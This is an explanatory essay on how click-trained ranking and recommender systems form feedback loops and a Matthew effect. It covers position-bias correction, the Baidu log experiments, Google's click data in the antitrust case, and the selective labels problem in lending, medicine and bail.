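# Clicks as a Stand-in for Satisfaction: Feedback Loops and the Matthew Effect in Ranking Systems

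## How a ranking system learns from its own output

A ranking system is software that picks a few items from a very large collection and puts them in order for one person. Search engines rank web pages, social networks rank posts, and shops and streaming services rank products, films and songs. A ranking system that works without a typed query is usually called a recommender system. The order matters because people look at only a small part of what is available. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) cites Instagram's report that its users saw just 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016.

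The companies that run ranking systems want to know whether people are glad to have seen what the software picked. Mostly they cannot find out, so they train the software on what people do, such as which results they click, which posts they answer and how long they watch. But clicks may favour the wrong items, and the software's earlier choices determine which items can collect clicks. How much damage this does, and where, is disputed.

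### From candidates to a sorted list

The social network X has published an unusually full account of one such system. It released the code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and updated it in May. The accompanying notes (X, 2026) describe the system's steps.

When a user opens the feed, the software fetches their recent history: the posts they liked, answered or shared, and the accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from a store of recent posts by followed accounts and from a search across the whole platform. For the search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for every post, and the search returns the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen.

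Prediction comes next. For each remaining post, a larger neural network estimates the probability that this user would take each of 15 actions. Liking, replying, reposting, clicking and lingering are among them, and so are muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a block, a post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block would score 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. The software lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network, sorts the remaining posts and shows the top of the list.

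*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) already treated the split between gathering candidates and ranking them as the classic design. That split may not last. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, 2026) reports that a single model at Yandex Music replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the ranking stages behind them, and that the number of active users rose by 1.41% in a live experiment. However, the model learned to rank entirely from another ranking model's scores, so the merger simplified the system but added no new evidence about what listeners like.

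After a user sees the ranked list, the software logs what they did with it, and engineers train the next version of the model on the log. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a circle in which users produce data, the data train a model, and the model selects what users see next. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs shape the data that later train it. X relies heavily on this loop. The company says it has removed every hand-engineered feature (an input that engineers devise as a sign of relevance) and most of its rules of thumb. Some adjustments remain, such as the score reduction for repeated authors, but the model learns what is relevant from engagement, meaning people's recorded behaviour toward items.

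A log of this kind differs from experimental data because the previous model decided what each user saw and favoured items it already scored highly, whereas an experimenter would ideally assign items at random. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how the resulting distortions build up from one retraining to the next, so that popular items become more dominant and obscure ones stay obscure. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated this loop, with periodic retraining, on data from online retail and music streaming. As their simulated users accepted more recommendations, each person's own consumption could become more varied even as demand across all users often became more concentrated on popular items.

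### Why clicks stand in for satisfaction

Satisfaction here means that a person, on reflection, is glad to have been shown an item. Engineers measure and optimise clicks as a proxy for it. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, point out that clicks cost far less to collect than explicit judgments, come in much larger quantities and put no burden on the user. After tracking the eyes of students searching with Google, they concluded that clicks were "informative but biased" as evidence of relevance.

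Clicks are also immediate. A platform may care about revenue, or about whether its users will still be around next year, but neither goal helps much in choosing which post to show someone at a given moment. Engagement does, because the platform gets a response, or the lack of one, for every post in the feed, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains. The essay gives YouTube as an example of a proxy going wrong. Until 2012 the company optimised for the rate at which people clicked on videos, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and it then switched to expected watch time. Watch time may be a better proxy, but it is still a record of behaviour.

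A platform can ask users how satisfied they were instead of inferring it from clicks. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a large commercial platform that used surveys to invite users to rate an item from their recent history. Only about 2% responded. Because asking about everything a person consumes would also be disruptive, the platform had roughly one survey answer for every few thousand engagement signals. An engineer who wants to know how a given user felt about a given item will therefore almost always have to guess, largely from behaviour.

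### The Matthew effect

The worry that early winners keep winning is older than the web. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert K. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly remarked that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. This happened when a famous and an obscure scientist wrote a paper together or made the same discovery independently. Merton named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "unto every one that hath shall be given". By his definition, scientists of considerable repute receive more recognition for a given contribution, and those who have not yet made their mark have such recognition withheld.

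Much of Merton's paper concerns attention, so it fits ranking systems rather well. Scientists cannot read everything (one study he cites found that a chemist read about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals), so they use an author's reputation to decide what to read. They then read a famous author's paper more carefully and so get more out of it. Merton saw some good in this, since a known name can bring a new result to notice quickly. He also saw harm in it, as when a committee of the British Association turned down a paper that was missing Lord Rayleigh's name, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

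Merton also describes the "41st chair." The French Academy has 40 seats, so it was bound to leave out people as talented as its members, including Descartes, Rousseau and Proust. Bad judgment explains some of the omissions, but Merton attributed more of them to the fixed number of seats. The top of a results page also has few places, so even a flawless ranker will leave out some good items. The more troubling question is whether those items get another chance later.

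In computing, "Matthew effect" has come to mean an early advantage that brings further advantage, so that small initial differences grow. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert gave a close relative of the idea, preferential attachment, a one-line form in *Emergence of scaling in random networks* (1999). The chance that a new link goes to item *i* is that item's share of all existing links:

Π(kᵢ) = kᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼ

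An item with 30 links out of 100 thus has a 30% chance of getting the next one. The formula does not include quality, so it is a useful extreme case but a poor description of most markets. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) notes that some products are better or cheaper than others and would be popular under any system. A lopsided distribution of clicks is therefore weak evidence of a Matthew effect. Establishing one requires showing that the ranking made the distribution more lopsided than people's tastes would have.

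### Two items and two slots

In a simple example, a page has two slots and 100 visitors. Eighty of them see the item in the first slot, and 20 see the item in the second. An item has exposure when it is placed where a user can see it. Position bias is the tendency of higher-placed items to be seen, and so clicked, more often regardless of their merit.

Item A gets clicks from 50% of the people who see it, and item B from 60%. B is more appealing, but A starts on top, perhaps because it arrived a day earlier. If 80 people see A and 20 see B, A gets 80 × 0.5 = 40 clicks and B gets 20 × 0.6 = 12. A ranker that sorts by clicks therefore keeps A on top.

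| Order on the page | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | All clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| B first, A second | 10 | 48 | 58 |

To match A's clicks from the second slot, B would need 40 clicks from the 20 people who see it, an impossible click rate of 200%. B would have kept the top slot just as securely if it had started there, so the starting order determines which item stays on top. When A starts there, the page gets six fewer clicks per 100 visitors than it would with B on top. More traffic does not correct the ranking. After a million visitors, A leads by 400,000 clicks to 120,000, which looks like overwhelming evidence in its favor.

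The lower item can overtake the upper one only if its click rate is more than four times as high, because the first slot gets four times the exposure. If just 10% of those who saw A clicked on it, A would collect 8 clicks to B's 12 and lose its place after the first round. Sorting by raw clicks therefore demotes very bad items, but it fails among items of roughly similar appeal, and most of a ranker's work is ordering such items.

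The ranker in the example is also cruder than anything a large company would use. Dividing each item's clicks by the number of people who saw it would recover the 50% and the 60% and put B on top. Correcting for position does the same thing when nobody knows exactly who saw what. The loop can also run without the same reader seeing the same item twice. X filters out posts a user has already seen, so one person's response there can affect only what other people see and which posts come later.

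### A wrong measure and missing evidence

A ranking system that learns from clicks can go wrong in two ways, which people who write about these systems often treat as one. Clicks can be a poor measure of satisfaction, so that the most-clicked items are not the ones people are glad to have seen. The click data can also be skewed, because past rankings determined which items had a chance to be clicked.

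In this example, the data are skewed even if clicks measure satisfaction perfectly. If every click on either item leaves a satisfied visitor, the page still produces 52 satisfied visits per 100 visitors when it could produce 58. Here B is a false negative, an item that the system rejects although it would have turned out well. In practice the problem is often worse, because an item left off the list gets no views and leaves no record. Chen and colleagues stress that a missing click can mean either that the person did not want the item or that they never knew about it, and it is often impossible to tell which from the log alone. Lenders and courts face a similar problem, called selective labels, in which outcomes are known only for the cases an earlier decision let through.

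Suppose the site shows each item equally often in each slot for a while, so that it measures both click rates correctly and moves B to the top. Suppose also that B owes its clicks to a misleading headline, and only a third of the people who click on B are glad they did, against nine in ten for A. With B on top, the page gets 58 clicks and 25 satisfied visits (16 from B and 9 from A). With A on top, it got 52 clicks and 40 satisfied visits (36 from A and 4 from B). The accurate click data therefore produced a worse ranking for visitors than the biased data had. Correcting for position can have this effect as long as the site still treats clicks as a measure of satisfaction.

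The shares of satisfied visitors in that example are invented, but real data show the same kind of gap. Christakopoulou and colleagues compared more than two million survey answers with how much of each item the respondent had completed. Higher ratings went with a higher median completion ratio, so behaviour was a useful guide to satisfaction, but people who had finished the same fraction of an item often gave it quite different ratings. Showing more items to more people would not close that gap, because the gap is between what people did and how they felt about it afterwards.

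People take four views of the problem, depending on how much weight they give each of these faults. Some think clicks are good evidence of what people find relevant, if engineers correct for position and a few similar distortions. Others think the worst mistakes never reach the log, since a system that does not show a good item collects no evidence that it was good. Critics of engagement hold that even a complete and undistorted record of clicks would favour the wrong items, because people click on many things they do not value. Sceptics reply that popular items are mostly popular because people want them, and that ranking adds little to that demand.

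## The case that clicks are informative once their biases are corrected

Researchers who want to correct click data accept that position bias is real, but they argue that it follows a regular pattern, so engineers can measure and remove it. If they are right, corrected clicks are good evidence of relevance, meaning how well a result fits what the person was looking for.

### What people look at before they click

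The best early evidence comes from an eye-tracking study that Joachims, Granka and colleagues first reported in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005). Cornell undergraduates answered ten questions, starting each with a Google search in their own words. For five questions they had to find a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan, and for the other five they had to find a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York.

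The first phase produced usable eye-tracking recordings from 29 students who saw Google's ordinary results. For the second phase, the researchers placed software between the browser and Google that could reorder the results. Of the 16 students with usable recordings, six saw Google's own order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw all the results on the page in reverse order. None of them suspected any manipulation. Separate judges, working from shuffled lists, ranked the same results by how promising they looked.

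The students did respond to relevance. When the page listed results in reverse order, they looked further down it, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. If they had clicked by position alone, they would have behaved the same way on both pages.

However, the students' clicks also favored the top result beyond its merits. Students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. The swapped pages help test whether this could be because Google usually puts the better result first. In 36 cases on those pages, the judges preferred the second result. Students clicked only on the first result in ten of these cases and only on the second in seven. Joachims and colleagues call this "trust bias", because people seem to trust the search engine to put the best result on top.

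They also found a "quality bias", in which people click on worse results when all the results on the page are worse. For clicks in the top five positions, the clicked results had an average rank of 2.67 in the judges' ordering when the page was normal or had its top two results swapped, and 3.27 when the page was reversed. A click therefore depends partly on the alternatives, so the same click rate can mean different things on different pages.

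The researchers addressed these biases by treating clicks as comparisons between results. If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, they probably thought the third looked better, since people mostly read from the top down and so had probably seen the second. In the first phase, these comparisons matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time and guessing would have matched 50% of the time. On the reversed pages, the comparisons matched 83.0% of the time. When judges assessed the full web pages instead of Google's short excerpts, the match was 78.2%, compared with 86.4% between judges.

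These figures are impressive for data that cost almost nothing, though they come from a few dozen students at one university. Accuracy also depends heavily on which results are compared. The rule that a result clicked later is better than one clicked earlier agreed with the judges' view of the excerpts only 46.9% of the time in the second phase, no better than chance.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that the successful rule can only favor a lower result over a higher one, so a ranker trained on such comparisons tends to reverse the list. They propose using every click and adjusting how much each one counts.

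### Dividing by the chance of being seen

The adjustment rests on the examination model, which splits the probability of a click into two parts:

P(click) = P(seen) × P(attractive, once seen)

In the simplest version of the model, the probability that someone sees an item depends only on its position in the ranking that produced the data. This probability is called the item's propensity. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for position by dividing each click by the propensity of the slot where it happened, so a click in a slot that one visitor in five looks at counts as five clicks.

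In the earlier example, item A had 40 clicks in a slot that 80% of visitors saw, and item B had 12 in a slot that 20% saw. The corrected totals are:

A: 40 / 0.8 = 50

B: 12 / 0.2 = 60

The order reverses, because these are the clicks each item would have received if all 100 visitors had seen it.

This works for any propensities above zero. Write *p* for an item's propensity and *r* for the chance that someone who sees it will click. Each visitor produces a click with probability *p* × *r*, and the correction values that click at 1/*p*. The average contribution per visitor is therefore

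p × r × (1/p) = r

The propensity cancels, leaving only the item's appeal. The resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. The same cancellation lets an engineer use old clicks to assess a ranking that nobody has seen yet. Joachims and colleagues score a ranking by adding up the positions of the relevant results, so a lower total is better. To estimate the total for a new ranking, they take each result clicked in the old one, divide its new position by its old propensity, and add up these values.

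An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in a particular sample. The variance of the weighted value from one visitor is

r/p − r²

which grows quickly as the propensity shrinks. It is 0.375 for A and 2.64 for B, about seven times as much. With 100 visitors, the typical error is about 6 clicks on A's estimate of 50 and about 16 on B's estimate of 60. If the two errors are independent, the corrected scores will put A ahead more than a quarter of the time, even though B is better. With 10,000 visitors that would almost never happen.

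Engineers often limit the variance by clipping, which sets a minimum propensity. This brings back some of the bias. With a minimum of 0.4, each click on B counts as 2.5 instead of five, so B scores 30 and A ranks first again. Clipping is most useful when data are scarce. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, the weighted ranker without clipping did worse than an uncorrected one on small datasets but overtook it as the data grew. The uncorrected ranker hardly improved with more clicks, because more data do not remove bias.

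The 2016 paper proves that, given enough data, mistaken clicks do not change which ranker comes out best, as long as people who see a relevant result are more likely to click than people who see an irrelevant one, and those rates do not vary with position. In one simulation, weighting helped considerably even though 59.8% of all clicks went to irrelevant results. The simulated users followed the examination model, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when real people do not.

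### Measuring attention by swapping results

A search engine cannot track its users' eyes, so Joachims and colleagues estimate propensities by swapping results. For a small random share of searches, the software swaps the top result with one further down. The same result then collects clicks in two positions, and any systematic difference between its click rates must come from position.

In the example, A gets 40 clicks per 100 visitors in the top slot and 10 in the second, so the second slot gets a quarter as many clicks as the first. The correction needs only that ratio. Dividing B's 12 clicks in the second slot by 0.25 gives 48, which is more than A's 40 and matches what B got when it was in the top slot.

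Swapping also picks up some trust bias, because it measures clicks lost for any reason, including lack of trust in lower results. A single number per position is enough if trust raises every item's click rate by the same factor. If trust helps weak results more than strong ones, the model must also let the click rate of a seen item depend on position.

The 2016 paper also includes a live test on a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the software swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. Even the least-noticed positions had a propensity of about 12% of the top one's. The researchers then trained a ranker on a little over 7,000 ordinary clicks, collected over 21 days. They compared it with other rankers, one at a time, by mixing both rankers' results into one list and counting which ranker's results drew more clicks.

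The corrected ranker won on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83 against the site's hand-tuned ranker. Against a ranker trained on the same clicks without correction, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102. This is good evidence that correcting for position can improve rankings for real users, even with a modest amount of data. Because clicks also decided the winner, the test could not detect clicks that people later regretted.

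### The test on Baidu's logs

Most support for these methods has come from simulated clicks. Researchers made a much larger trial possible by releasing logs from Baidu, one of the world's most heavily used search engines. The data cover 1.2 billion search sessions, and experts graded the relevance of results for about 7,000 queries. The researchers found that standard corrections brought no significant overall gain.

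*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to doubt that result. The original experiments took their propensities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's data, and all the rankers scored below a random ordering. Hager and colleagues cleaned the data and estimated position bias in four ways. Three of these used pages that had appeared in several positions in the ordinary logs, so they didn't require deliberately swapping results. The four estimates broadly agreed, and they showed that users clearly favored the top of the results page, so there was a position bias to correct.

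The team then trained rankers on about 1.8 million sessions and compared their rankings with the experts' grades. The score in the table adds up the grades of the top ten results, giving more weight to higher positions. All the click-trained rankers in the table used the same language-model summaries of queries and documents as input.

| What the ranker learned from | Correction for position | Score |
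|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random order) | None | 6.69 |
| Clicks, one result at a time | None | 7.55 |
| Clicks, one result at a time | Inverse propensity weighting | 7.44 |
| Clicks, whole page at once | None | 7.84 |
| Clicks, whole page at once | Inverse propensity weighting | 7.89 |
| Clicks, pairs of results (LambdaRank) | None | 8.23 |
| Clicks, pairs of results (LambdaRank) | Pairwise debiasing | 8.22 |
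| No clicks (BM25) | None | 9.54 |

Correcting for click bias made little difference, and whether it helped or hurt depended on the method. How the ranker compared results mattered far more. The worst result for the click-based approach was that BM25, a decades-old formula that scores documents by how well their words match the query, beat every click-trained ranker in the study without using any clicks. Some of those rankers had the BM25 score among their inputs and still did worse than the score by itself.

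The team also trained full language models from scratch on the clicks. Correction had larger effects on these models, but often made them worse. Inverse propensity weighting lowered the best model's score from 8.48 to 7.45, while a different correction raised a weaker model's score from 7.25 to 7.46.

Yet correction did improve click prediction in every comparison where the researchers could measure it. The methods had learned something true about users, but it did not help them match the experts' grades. The experts and the users may have wanted different things. The test may also have put the click-trained rankers at a disadvantage, because they trained only on results from Baidu's first page, whereas the experts also graded documents from among the top 1,000 candidates, many of them presumably poor. A word-matching formula may be particularly good at filtering those out. Baidu's existing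 ranker may also have been so good that little could be learned from its logs.

Hager and colleagues stress that their findings apply only to this dataset. Even so, the results are strong evidence against the idea that correcting for position is enough to turn clicks into expert-quality judgments. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that correction shows what people would click on if position did not matter, because the test did not measure that directly.

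Later work has improved the scores but has not settled the question. *RewardRank* (2025) learns from whether a page of results received any click. It scored 8.42 on the same measure, higher than the click-trained rankers it was compared with but lower than the 9.54 that Hager and colleagues reported for BM25. In the same comparison, LambdaRank with no position correction still beat both versions of inverse propensity weighting.

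Other researchers have questioned the assumption that everyone looks at a page in the same way. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, let the correction vary between users. If patient people who scroll further also have different tastes, for example, an average propensity would give their clicks the wrong weight. Niu and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased under mild assumptions and has lower variance than the obvious alternative of calculating a separate propensity for each user and result. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) still describes current methods as having important theoretical and practical limits. A decade after the original proof, the mathematics is secure, but there is surprisingly little public evidence of large gains in working search engines.

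### Click data in *United States v. Google*

Companies nevertheless value clicks highly, and an antitrust case against Google has made some of the details public. The U.S. Justice Department and a group of states sued the company in 2020. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely by paying browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies describes several Google systems that learn from users.

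Google's Navboost works much like a giant table of what people searched for and which web results they clicked. A broader system called Glue covers everything on the results page, including maps and images, and also records how long people stay on the page and where they hover. RankEmbed is a neural network that finds documents whose meaning fits a query even when some words do not match. Google trains it on a sample of search logs and grades from human raters, so the company does not rely on clicks alone.

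Navboost uses 13 months of user data, which would take Microsoft's Bing more than 17 years to collect. Much of the benefit of having so much data comes from rare queries. The variance formula suggests that this is because a smaller search engine may see a rare query only once or twice, and a few clicks are weak evidence of which result is best. The founder of the rival DuckDuckGo testified that access to Google's data could speed up parts of his company's work by years, though he had an obvious interest in getting it.

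Judge Mehta held that this advantage reinforced itself, because more users bring more clicks, clicks improve the results, and better results help keep users. This resembles a Matthew effect among search engines rather than among the pages they rank. In the court's view, Google's contracts unlawfully strengthened the cycle by keeping queries and the resulting data away from rivals.

The record also contains evidence that ranking quality does not always depend on having more clicks. RankEmbed gave better results than earlier ranking models while using only a hundredth as much data. The court also refused to make Google share the data it uses to train its generative AI models, because the plaintiffs had not shown that search data gave those products an edge. A better model can evidently make up for some missing clicks, although RankEmbed still drew its sample from Google's very large logs.

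The court ordered Google to share the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors at least twice, but let it keep the models. Google appealed, arguing that it won its users on merit. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reports that data sharing had not begun when Google filed its brief in May 2026, because the licensing and privacy terms were unsettled. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn the decision that lets Google keep paying for placement, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

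If the order survives, it will be an unusually direct test of what a rival can do with Google's clicks. The case is already strong evidence that clicks help a search engine find relevant results. It is weaker evidence for the corrections discussed here, because the court's findings concern how much user data Google has, not how much of its success comes from removing position bias.

### When the logs cannot give an answer

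A larger log does not always help. Suppose A has always been first and B always second, and they get 40 and 12 clicks per 100 visitors. These numbers fit the original example, in which 20% of visitors see the second slot and 60% of those click on B, making B better than A. They fit equally well if 40% see the second slot and 30% of those click, which would make B worse than A. A million more visitors would produce the same proportions, so we still couldn't tell which explanation is correct.

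*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) examines this problem in two-tower models, which are popular in industry. One tower estimates an item's relevance from its features, the other estimates the effect of its position, and the model combines the two estimates to predict clicks. After training, engineers rank with the relevance tower alone, which works only if training has correctly separated the effect of relevance from that of position.

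The paper proves that swaps can make the separation possible without every item appearing in every position. It is enough if one item has appeared in positions one and two, another in positions two and three, and so on, until the swaps connect all the positions. Similar items can sometimes replace identical ones, because if two nearly identical pages appear in different positions, the difference in their clicks is some evidence of the effect of position. However, the more features a model uses to describe each page, the fewer pages count as nearly identical.

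Earlier studies had found that these models got worse when they learned from the logs of better rankers. The 2025 paper attributes much of this to errors in the models themselves. The old ranking does no harm if a model describes user behavior perfectly and the data make it possible to separate relevance from bias. But if the model is slightly wrong and its errors correlate with the positions the old ranker gave items, the old ranking can make those errors worse.

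In one simulation, the old ranker used 136 features and the new model was given only the first 100. The new model then estimated the effect of position incorrectly, and the error grew as the old rankings became less random. Something similar could happen at a company whose old system followed undocumented business rules. Weighting the data by how often each item had appeared in each position removed most of the added error when the rankings had varied, but had no effect when the order had been completely fixed.

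Those who favor correction accept these limits. Hager and colleagues recommend collecting some randomized data but warn that this can make the service worse for users. The original proof by Joachims and colleagues requires every relevant item to have a propensity above zero. In their live test, they assumed that people saw results below position 21 as often as the result at position 21. This let them apply the formula to those lower results but added no new information.

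If a third item, C, never appears on the two-slot page, it has no clicks and a propensity of zero, so the correction would have to divide zero by zero.

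## The case that a system's own decisions hide its mistakes

An item like C, which never appears on the page, gets no clicks whether it is worthless or the best thing on the site. Lenders have the same problem. A bank sees the loss when a borrower defaults, but if it turns away someone who would have repaid, it never finds out that it made a mistake. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, counts a gain for every loan that is repaid, a loss for every default and zero for every refusal, because the true cost of a refusal cannot be known.

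### What the log leaves out

Suppose a site has 1,000 candidate items for one user, and 100 of them would please her. The system shows her 100 items, and 60 of those please her. Suppose also that she clicks on every item shown that pleases her and no others, which sets aside the question of whether clicks measure satisfaction.

| | Would please her | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 60 | 40 | 100 |
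| Not shown | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The log contains only the first row. Engineers can look up the 40 bad items the system showed and try to work out what went wrong. But they can't use the log to distinguish the 40 good items it missed from the 860 it was right to leave out. The page had room for all 100 good items, so the system didn't miss these 40 for lack of space, which was the problem in Merton's 41st chair.

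Precision is the share of shown items that please the user. Here it is 60 out of 100, or 60%, and anyone with the log can calculate it. Recall is the share of pleasing items that the system shows. It is also 60%, but calculating it requires the second row. If the 900 unshown items included 340 good ones instead of 40, the log would be identical, but recall would be 60 out of 400, or 15%.

An engineer could fill the gap by labeling every unshown item as unwanted. Of these 900 labels, 860 would be right, but the other 40 would be on items she would like and wasn't shown. A perfect ranker would pick exactly the 100 items she would like, but these labels would count only 60 of them as right, the same score as the existing system. A team comparing the two on past data would see no reason to switch.

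Medical datasets often contain labels of this kind. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study models trained on records that count untested patients as healthy. If doctors decide whom to test using only recorded information, then for patients with the same record

P(labeled ill) = P(tested) × P(ill)

Medical testing data has the same form as the examination model of clicks, since an illness is recorded only if the patient is tested. Suppose 20% of both the men and the women with certain symptoms are ill, but doctors test 80% of the men and 40% of the women. If untested patients are counted as healthy, the recorded rates will be 16% and 8%. A model trained on those labels would recommend fewer tests for women, and more of their illnesses would go unrecorded. Chang and Wiens replace the healthy labels of untested patients with estimated probabilities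 of illness, adjusted for how likely each patient was to be tested. Their method reduced the gap between groups in simulations, but it cannot learn about patients who had no chance of a test.

### Learning only from accepted cases

The alternative is to leave out the cases with unknown outcomes. Write X for what the model knows about a case, Y for the outcome, and D = 1 if someone accepted the applicant or showed the item. The designer wants P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the features. Training on accepted cases gives

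P(Y | X, D = 1)

which is the probability of the outcome given the features and the fact of acceptance. As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, such a model answers a question about people whom somebody had already picked out.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives two conditions for correcting the difference. The data must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and every kind of case must have had some chance of acceptance. If both hold, inverse propensity weighting works. But if the bank never accepts a certain kind of applicant, no choice of weights will help, as with item C.

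Cases with zero probability of being observed are common. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that in New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so court records may never show what they would do if released. Any strict cutoff has the same effect. If a ranker always shows only the 100 highest-scoring items, the item in 101st place has no chance of being shown.

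One objection is that models generalize. A ranker can use clicks on similar songs to estimate the appeal of a song nobody has heard. Lenders do something comparable. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes "reject inference by extrapolation", in which a model fitted to accepted applicants fills in the missing outcomes of refused ones. The objection holds when the refused cases closely resemble accepted ones, as when a new song is nearly identical to many that already have clicks.

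How far this can go depends on how quickly outcomes change from one case to the next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) bounds the effect by assuming that the probability of repayment changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two applicants. Suppose L is 0.15 and a group of accepted applicants repays 70% of the time. A refused applicant one unit away must then have a repayment probability between 55% and 85%. At three units the range is 25% to 100%, which is too wide to be very informative.

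The researchers simulated a lender that saw 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Using these ranges for refused applicants kept the lender's model much closer to the one full information would have produced than training on accepted applicants alone did. The results held up well when they set L too high or too low by half. However, a lender with a strict cutoff cannot estimate L from accepted cases alone, because repayment might fall sharply, or rise, just beyond the cutoff. The researchers supplied the correct value in their main experiments and, in another, estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. Generalizing from similar items therefore recovers some of the missing evidence, but it requires an assumption that cannot be tested using the log.

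### When the reasons for a decision are missing

Weighting can fail even when every case has some chance of acceptance. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) gives a medical example in which models ranked patients worse than chance.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. It shows some heart attacks clearly, but some patients whose hearts are suddenly short of blood have a normal ECG. Doctors can see the arteries by threading a catheter into them, but they do this only when they have enough reason for concern. A patient with a normal ECG usually has the procedure because of another worrying sign, such as severe symptoms or a blood test result.

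Selective testing can make a normal ECG look like a warning sign. Suppose 10% of people with normal ECGs have hidden disease, and doctors test 80% of the people with the disease but only 10% of those without it. Of 1,000 people with normal ECGs, doctors test 80 who have the disease and 90 who don't, so 47% of tested patients are ill. Among the 830 untested people, 20 are ill, or 2.4%. A model trained only on the ECGs of tested patients may learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of disease.

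The researchers trained three ECG models on catheterized emergency patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. A model's score was the probability that it ranked a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Among catheterized patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770. Nobody knew the state of untested patients' arteries, so for them the team checked who had a major cardiovascular event within 30 days. The same models scored between 0.381 and 0.478 on that outcome. The untested group was far larger, with 65,854 emergency visits compared with 2,437 for the catheterized group.

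The drop is hard to interpret by itself because those scores are for different outcomes. A second experiment kept the outcome and the untested patients the same but changed what the models had learned to predict. All of these models were trained on a hospital dataset from Chongqing, China, in which every patient had undergone catheterization. The model for blocked arteries that cause a heart attack, which often leave signs on an ECG, scored 0.709. The model for unstable angina, which often leaves no signs, scored 0.310. Among the tenth of untested patients ranked lowest by the angina model, 34.3% had an event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth ranked highest.

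Selective testing may not explain all of that reversal, though. The angina model also scored below chance, at 0.402, for 30-day events among catheterized patients. Unstable angina, by definition, involves no detectable damage to the heart muscle, so the model may have learned to give low scores to ECGs that show a heart attack.

The team's simulation isolates the mechanism better. A model trained on tested patients scored 0.378 among untested ones. Weighting patients by their chance of being tested, estimated from the information available to the model, left the score at 0.378. Weights that also accounted for the doctors' hidden reasons for testing raised it to 0.638. Every simulated patient had some chance of being tested, so the failure came entirely from leaving out those reasons.

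Engineers who work on ranking software have an advantage here because they can log all the inputs behind its decisions. They lose it if human editors made some of the choices, or if a new model lacks inputs that the old one used.

### Borrowing evidence from other decision-makers

A court finds out whether a defendant would return for their court date only if the judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name in machine learning, with bail as its main example. The paper used differences between judges, since a defendant whom one judge detains might have gone free under another. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the outcomes hidden by detention are the ones that courts' risk-assessment tools try to predict.

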